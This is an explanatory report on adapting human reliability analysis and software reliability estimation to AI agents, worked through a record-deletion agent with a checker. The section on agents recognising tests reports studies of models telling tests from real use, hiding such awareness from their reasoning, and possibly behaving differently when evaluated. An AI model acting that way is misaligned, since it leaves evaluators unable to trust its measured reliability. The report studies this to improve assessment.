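Even 3,000 different scenarios give a misleading estimate if their mix of tasks doesn't match the agent's actual work. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of record look-ups and 10% of merges. In a company where 90% of the work is look-ups and the rest is merges, its failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 1.9%. In a company where the work is half look-ups and half merges, the same agent fails 5.5% of the time. Software engineers call the distribution of tasks a program is given in actual use its operational profile.

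Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest building a profile for a language model by collecting logs from the deployed system, sorting the tasks into categories, counting the tasks in each, and updating each category's share as new logs arrive. Their method, HIP-LLM, uses the profile to estimate reliability, which they define as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. It groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as data science in Python.

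HIP-LLM starts by counting the successes in each subdomain and combining them with the analyst's prior belief, which can be thought of as a number of imaginary earlier runs. If an agent succeeds at 95 of 100 merges, an optimist might add nine imaginary successes and one failure, which gives a success rate of 104/110, or 94.5%. A pessimist who adds five of each gets 100/110, or 90.9%. HIP-LLM uses a range of starting beliefs and reports the resulting range of estimates. With 950 successes in 1,000 merges, the same two beliefs give 95.0% and 94.6%, so the starting belief hardly matters.

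Subdomains in the same domain also inform each other. If the analyst has only a few results for one kind of coding task, HIP-LLM moves its estimate towards the average for coding. It treats the domains themselves as independent. Finally, it weights each subdomain and domain by its share of use:

success rate on a random task = sum of (share of use × success rate) over all kinds of task

probability of no failure in n tasks = (success rate on a random task)^n

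In a test on two coding and two reading benchmarks, four models had expected success rates of about 80% to 87% on the next task. At these rates, the chance of completing ten tasks without a failure is 11% to 25%.

The profile made a large difference for one model, GPT-4o, which answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on the other. Raising the second benchmark's share of the profile from 10% to 90% lowers GPT-4o's average from 87% to 59%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from 89% to 85%. But the 55% may be a mistake, because another part of the paper ranks GPT-4o above two models that scored over 80% on that benchmark.

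HIP-LLM has not yet been tested with a real operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set the profile's shares by benchmark size, which is unrelated to how people use the models. In a simulation where they knew the true reliability, using the true profile brought the estimate closer to it with a small sample but not with a large one, so the simulation shows little about how much a better profile helps.

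The method also assumes that tasks are independent and that each begins in a fresh session. The researchers say this assumption fails for agents that have memory or make a sequence of tool calls. An engineer can partly avoid the problem by counting a whole run, from instruction to final result, as one task, as analysts do with reactor shutdown software. But the runs are still not independent if the agent saves notes from one to the next.

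If an emergency makes up one task in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 tasks has a 74% chance of containing none, so the agent's overall reliability could look excellent even if it fails in every emergency. A fault tree uses the probability of an error given that the emergency has happened, so a safety analyst has to test emergencies separately and in large numbers. The analyst can then use the operational profile within the emergency to decide how often each combination of alarms and broken gauges should appear in the tests.

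### When the agent recognises a test

Operators know when they are in a simulator and expect something to go wrong, so they will probably notice an alarm sooner than they would at the end of a quiet night shift. An error rate measured in a simulator may therefore be too low for real work, and analysts have to use their judgement to adjust it.

Language models can often tell tests from real use as well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like roughly eight or nine times in ten, compared with five for guessing. The newest model from each of the three main developers did better than its predecessors. Writing style explains a little of the models' success, because they all tended to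 see records written by Claude as real use, but Li and colleagues partly corrected for this.

Asking models whether they are being tested measures whether they can recognise a test, but an agent at work might never consider the question. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. It treats this rate as a lower bound on how often they recognised one, because a model may recognise a test without writing so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that was trained to leave such remarks out of its reasoning but could still infer from the prompt that it was being tested.

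Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open models and found little effect on their answers. It also cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly against their instructions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

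Suppose an agent recognises 80% of its tests and never fails those, but treats the rest like real work. Only 600 of 3,000 clean runs then provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the 3/n bound rises from 0.001 to 3/600, or 0.005. If it recognised every test, the clean runs would give no bound. An engineer can't take the recognition rate from EvalDetectBench, because its score measures how well models rank records when asked, not how often an agent notices a test and acts on it. The tests that an agent recognises may also be the most dramatic ones, such as a plant with five alarms at once, so the estimate could be least reliable for the emergencies that matter most.

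The effect should depend on the type of error. An agent that recognises a test can avoid breaking a rule more easily than it can avoid misreading a valve number, although it might check its work more carefully. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it has detected that its actions have no consequences.

Tests that replay real tasks from the company's logs should be harder for an agent to recognise than tests built from invented tasks. But the engineer still has to compare the test results with results from actual use. Suppose the engineer estimates from the tests that an agent's error probability is below 0.001, and the agent then fails five of its first 1,000 real tasks. Even if the probability were 0.001, five or more failures would occur less than 0.4% of the time. Most likely, either the tests were easier than the real work or the agent behaved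 differently during the tests.

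## What would a human reliability analysis of an agent look like?

Suppose a company uses one agent to delete outdated customer records in batches of 50 and a second to check each batch before deletion. An analyst could follow the steps of an ordinary human reliability analysis (HRA), from breaking down the task to accounting for error recovery. The numbers in this example are invented.

### Tasks and failure events

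The company's policy is to delete the record of anyone who has bought nothing for five years, unless there is an open complaint or a court order to keep the record.

| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| First agent reads the instruction | Takes "inactive" to mean that the customer hasn't logged in |
| First agent searches for old records | Uses the wrong date field |
| First agent looks for complaints and court orders | Overlooks one in a separate table |
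| First agent writes the list of 50 records | Copies a record number wrongly |
| Second agent checks the list | Approves a list that contains an error |
| First agent deletes the records | Deletes a record that isn't on the list |

The analyst can combine the errors in the first four steps into one failure event, "the list includes a record that the company should keep". The company loses the record only if the checker also approves the list, so the two events go under an AND gate. A simple program can prevent the last error in the table by blocking any deletion that isn't on the approved list. Leaving an outdated record off the list is a separate failure event, and a checker that looks only at the list can't detect it.

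The analyst also has to decide what counts as one opportunity to fail. Here it is a batch, so an error probability of 0.01 means that one list in 100 contains at least one wrong record. For people, the analyst might have to calculate this figure from the separate steps. Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues note in *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events* that there has been no clear guidance on doing this when a simulation calculates error probabilities step by step. With an agent, an engineer can avoid the problem by running whole batches and counting the wrong lists.

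### A base rate and two factors

Tests show that the agent gets 1% of lists wrong when the instruction is clear and the session is short. This happens to equal SPAR-H's default for diagnosis, but it comes from running the agent. A long context, after many batches in the same session, triples the error probability. An ambiguous instruction, such as "remove inactive customers", quadruples it. For a batch with both conditions, the analyst multiplies:

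0.01 × 3 × 4 = 0.12

The engineer then tests the two conditions together.

| | Clear instruction | Ambiguous instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Short context | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Long context | 0.03 | 0.12 predicted, 0.30 measured |

The measured error probability is two and a half times the prediction, possibly because the agent overlooks a message at the start of the session that explains what "inactive" means. The agent needs this message only when the instruction is ambiguous. It finds the message in a short session, but in a long one it may miss it among hundreds of search results.

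No formula that uses only the separate effects can reliably predict the joint one, because the same separate effects could occur in an agent that always remembers the first message. SPAR-H's correction, which multiplies the odds, gives 0.11, which still misses the measured value. Adding the two increases to the baseline gives 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.06, which is even further off.

### Adding the checker

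The analyst can continue with the predicted 0.12 to keep the checker's effect separate from the interaction. Suppose the checker misses 10% of wrong lists on average. If the two agents' errors are independent, the chance that a wrong list gets through is 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012. Under THERP's high dependence, the checker misses 55% of the first agent's wrong lists, and the chance rises to 0.12 × 0.55 = 0.066. In 1,000 such batches, the company would wrongly delete records in about 12 if the errors are independent and about 66 under high dependence.

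High dependence is the more plausible assumption if both agents have the same weights and read the same ambiguous instruction. The company could reduce the dependence by giving the checker the full written policy instead of the first agent's instruction. It could also check the purchase dates with an ordinary database query instead of a language model.

With the measured 0.30, the two results become 0.030 and 0.165. An analyst who multiplies the factors and assumes independence would predict 0.012 when the true figure could be 0.165, almost 14 times as high.

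### Human factors overlap and interact too

Multiplying factors is questionable for people too. In *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) reviewed the practice for the NRC and interviewed eight developers and researchers of HRA methods. They found that multiplication was largely a convention, which seems to go back to THERP. Most methods treat the factors as independent, although all but one of the interviewees thought the factors probably depend on each other.

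Experiments on people, such as studies of heat combined with noise, mostly suggest that the effects of different factors add up, and rarely show a joint effect larger than the sum. Most tested no more than two factors, so they provide little evidence about worse combinations. IDHEAS-ECA already adds the effects of 17 of its 20 factors. If effects do add up in people, multiplying them will usually overestimate people's errors, whereas it underestimates the invented agent's.

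Overlapping definitions are another reason for overestimates. In *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, Groth (2009) analysed 158 human errors from 29 events at nuclear plants. Most of them came from an NRC database that describes its 11 factors through more than 250 specific details. When Groth sorted these details into a new scheme, about 40% could have belonged to more than one factor. Inadequate supervision, for example, appeared under both work processes and team dynamics, so an analyst could count one bad supervisor twice. Laumann and Rasmussen interviewed consultants who use SPAR-H in the petroleum industry, and they also want new descriptions of its factors with less overlap.

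An analyst can easily make the same mistake with an agent. Counting the long context as both "complexity" and "workload" raises the prediction from 0.12 to 0.01 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 0.36. This is closer to the measured 0.30, but only because one error partly cancels another.

Even well-defined conditions often occur together. After merging the factors into nine groups, Groth found a correlation of 0.51 between poor training and heavy loads on the worker, such as time pressure or a sense of urgency. Poor attitude went with adequate knowledge more often than with inadequate knowledge, perhaps because experienced workers know more shortcuts. In *Inter-relationships between performance shaping factors for human reliability analysis*, Park, Jung and Kim (2020) found a correlation of 0.65 between stress and lack of time across 64 events at Korean nuclear plants. An analyst can use these correlations to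 judge which conditions are likely to occur together, but not how much worse people perform when they do.

Groth also looked for "error contexts", combinations of factors that raise the probability of error by more than their separate effects. The most important one combined poor training, poor teamwork, heavy loads and complexity. But the analysis included only errors, and to find out whether a context makes errors more likely, one also needs to know how often it occurs when people succeed. Groth gives the formula:

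P(error given context) = P(context given error) × P(error) / P(context)

Suppose that 3% of an agent's lists are wrong, and that half of the wrong lists come from long sessions with ambiguous instructions. If 3.6% of the correct lists also come from such sessions, these sessions produce 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.036 × 0.97 ≈ 0.05 of all lists, and their error probability is 0.015 / 0.05 = 0.30. If half of the correct lists come from such sessions, their error probability is 0.03, the same as the overall rate.

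Groth couldn't calculate this because the database had too little detail about successes, and she describes her models as illustrations of a method. An agent's logs can record successes in as much detail as failures, so an engineer can do the calculation for an agent.

The engineer can also create the combinations deliberately. Eight conditions that are each either present or absent have 256 combinations but only 28 pairs. The engineer could test each pair and then try larger combinations of the conditions that interact. Many interactions may be too small to matter. *Performance shaping factor dependency assessment*, a study of aviation accidents, reports 16 combinations in which one factor acts partly through another, but classes only eight of these effects as large enough to include in an analysis.

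### Which SPAR-H factors to keep

| SPAR-H factor | Verdict | What the analyst would record for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Redefine | Limits on time, tokens and tool calls |
| Stress | Drop | Nothing under this name |
| Complexity | Keep | Number of actions, and missing or misleading information |
| Experience and training | Redefine | Checked examples in memory, and how common the task is in training text |
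| Procedures | Keep | Missing, wrong or ambiguous instructions |
| Human-machine interface | Redefine | What the tools accept and return |
| Fitness for duty | Drop | Nothing, but check the configuration before work starts |
| Work processes | Redefine | Permissions, reviews and handovers |

**Available time.** The agent may reach a limit before it has looked for complaints. In a simulator experiment, Park and colleagues rated time as insufficient if a task needed more than 80% of the time available. An analyst could apply the same threshold to tool calls. If a batch usually takes 40 calls and the program stops the agent after 45, the task needs 89% of the limit, so the analyst would rate the time as insufficient.

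**Stress.** SPAR-H's stress factor includes mental strain, physical strain and excessive workload. For an agent, workload belongs under complexity or context, and the effects of threats in a prompt on accuracy belong under wording, so neither needs a stress multiplier.

Long sequences of actions and misleading readings can plausibly cause errors in both people and agents. The analyst should therefore keep complexity as a factor but set its value from tests, because a task that looks simple to a person may be hard for an agent.

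**Experience and training.** Instead of years on the job, the analyst would measure how much the agent's stored examples of similar batches help.

**Procedures** contributed to 73% of the Korean events that Park and colleagues studied, more than any other factor. They should matter at least as much for an agent that knows the company's policy only from its instructions. The ambiguous instruction in the example falls under this factor.

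SPAR-H's definition of the human-machine interface covers displays, controls, layout and the quality of the information from instruments. Layout matters only if the agent works through a screen, but the quality of information always matters. For example, a search tool that returns the first 100 complaints without indicating that there are more could easily lead the agent to produce a wrong list.

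**Fitness for duty** covers fatigue, illness and drug use, which have no close counterpart in an agent, and distraction, which the analyst can record under context. For an agent, that leaves only whether the right model version is running with the right settings, and an engineer can check that before the work starts instead of estimating a multiplier. The factor is awkward for people too, because, as Groth points out, in a nuclear plant "unfit for duty" suggests misconduct, although people can't avoid being ill or tired.

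**Work processes.** An agent has no safety culture, but the company that runs it does. The company decides who approves a new instruction and whether the agent may delete records or only archive them. Ezell and colleagues would count some of these decisions among the system factors. Many of the decisions don't change the agent's error rate. Archiving records instead of deleting them, for instance, makes an error easier to reverse, so it belongs with recovery in the analysis.

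The analyst should add four factors. The first is context, including its length and the errors it already contains. The second is wording, modeled as a random term for any text the engineer doesn't control. The third is conflict between the goal and the rules, for example when the company tells the agent to delete 50 records but only 40 are outdated. The fourth is hostile text, such as instructions to the agent that a customer could write in a complaint. The model version should not be another factor, since a new version can change the base rate and every multiplier at once.

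### The same case as software and as hardware

An analyst could also ignore these factors and estimate the agent's reliability as if the agent were ordinary software. This estimate requires the operational profile, which is the mix of batches in actual use. Suppose the company's batches are as follows.

| Session and instruction | Share of batches | Wrong lists | Wrong lists missed by the checker | Batches with wrong deletions, per 10,000 |
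|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, clear | 70% | 1% | 10% | 7 |
| Long, clear | 15% | 3% | 10% | 4.5 |
| Short, ambiguous | 10% | 4% | 10% | 4 |
| Long, ambiguous | 5% | 30% | 55% | 82.5 |
| All batches | 100% | 3.05% | 32% | 98 |

A large random sample of batches would show that about 3% of lists are wrong and that about 1% of batches lead to wrong deletions after the check. The analyst would need no multipliers and no assumption about dependence, because the sample already includes the effects of both. But the overall figures don't show that one kind of batch causes 84% of the wrong deletions. The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues can estimate reliability separately for different kinds of task, but the analyst would have to know to divide the tasks by session length and ambiguity.

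Someone also has to decide which lists are wrong. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) compares a coin toss, whose result anyone can see, with a language-model service, where people or models have to judge the recorded evidence and may disagree. Two employees could disagree about who counts as an "inactive" customer, and that would change the measured error rate.

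A hardware-style analysis would give a failure rate over time. If the company runs 40 batches a day, it can expect 1.2 wrong lists a day before the check, which helps it decide how many staff it needs to correct errors. But the rate doubles if the company runs twice as many batches and is zero when the agent has no work, whereas a pump can rust while on standby.

A hybrid analysis keeps HRA's tasks, failure events, conditions and recovery but takes every number from tests of the agent. To measure the checker's miss rate, the engineer gives the checker wrong lists that the first agent produced under each condition. In the example, the checker misses 10% of wrong lists in three kinds of batch and 55% in the fourth.

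The hybrid also shows what to fix. Replacing the ambiguous instruction in long sessions with a clear one reduces the number of batches with wrong deletions from 98 to 17 per 10,000. Keeping the ambiguous instruction but starting a new session for those batches works almost as well. Either change is enough because most of the errors occur only when both conditions are present. An analyst who assumed the factors were independent and multiplied them would have expected the clearer instruction to prevent wrong deletions in fewer than five batches per 10,000, instead of 81.

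The hybrid takes more work than a random sample, and the engineer has to repeat the tests after each update. It also covers only the conditions on the analyst's list, so counting wrong deletions in actual use is still necessary.

These counts don't distinguish a duplicate address from a record that a court has ordered the company to keep. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation certification sets target failure probabilities by severity, with the lowest targets for the worst failures. The analyst could likewise split the failure event in two and set a much stricter limit for records under court order.

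### SHERPA for people and AI

One proposal is to extend SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, to AI. David Embrey published the method in 1986. An analyst using it breaks a task into steps and considers how each could go wrong. Dominic Furniss points out that SHERPA has always allowed analysts to assign steps to non-human agents, in *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a blog post from the consultancy Human Reliability written with help from Claude.

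Furniss proposes mapping human and AI steps together. In his example, an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. With AI, these three steps become seven. The AI monitors the reading and alerts the operator, who reviews its recommendation and confirms or overrides it. The AI then makes the adjustment, the operator monitors the result, and the supervisor reviews the AI's log. The longer list shows where a person has to notice an error or take over.

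Before drawing this map, the analyst should find out how people do the work in practice. Furniss describes intensive-care nurses who sometimes gave patients urgent, low-risk drugs without a prescription when no doctor was available. A system designed from the hospital's written rules would have blocked this. Similarly, if employees have quietly kept the records of customers who return every six years, an agent that follows the written policy perfectly will delete those records and still pass a test based on the policy.

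The extension is less useful for estimating an agent's own error probability. Its list of AI failures mixes errors, such as miscalculation, with causes of errors, such as biased training data. Most of the new performance factors describe the work of the person working alongside the AI, such as how often that person has to intervene and how hard it is to take over. Furniss gives no error probabilities and doesn't test whether different analysts would find the same failures.

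Other researchers use agents to study human reliability. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play the control-room crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulated Three Mile Island crew took 134.8 minutes to correct its diagnosis, compared with 138 minutes in the real accident. But a separate moderator agent secretly corrected crew members who recovered in a historically implausible way, so the close match is weak evidence that the agents behave like operators.

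### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the whole risk assessment instead of the operator. They doubt that component failure rates or the average time between failures are enough for AI. An engineer can calculate a power grid's reliability from its generators and transformers, but can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways that nobody has included in the fault tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise notes that traditional risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance.

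Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The comparison overstates the difficulty for the record-deletion agent, because its weights stay fixed between updates and an engineer can restrict its tools. It fits better if the agent can write its own programs or change its stored instructions.

Their method starts from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and available actions. Assessors trace how each aspect could lead to harm, and also work backwards from possible harms to the aspects that could cause them. For the record-deletion agent, an assessor could start from its permission to delete and work forwards to a customer who can't prove a purchase. The assessor could also work backwards from the harm "the company can't comply with a court order" and might find that the agent can delete the backups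 too. The assessor would not have found this from the table of six steps, because deleting backups isn't part of the task.

The assessors then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and document their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Broad bands are sensible for catastrophes that have never happened, where a precise probability would be misleading, but they are less suitable for choosing a checker. With a band from 0.01 to 0.1, the company would get the same rating whether its two agents fail independently (0.012) or usually make the same mistake (0.066).
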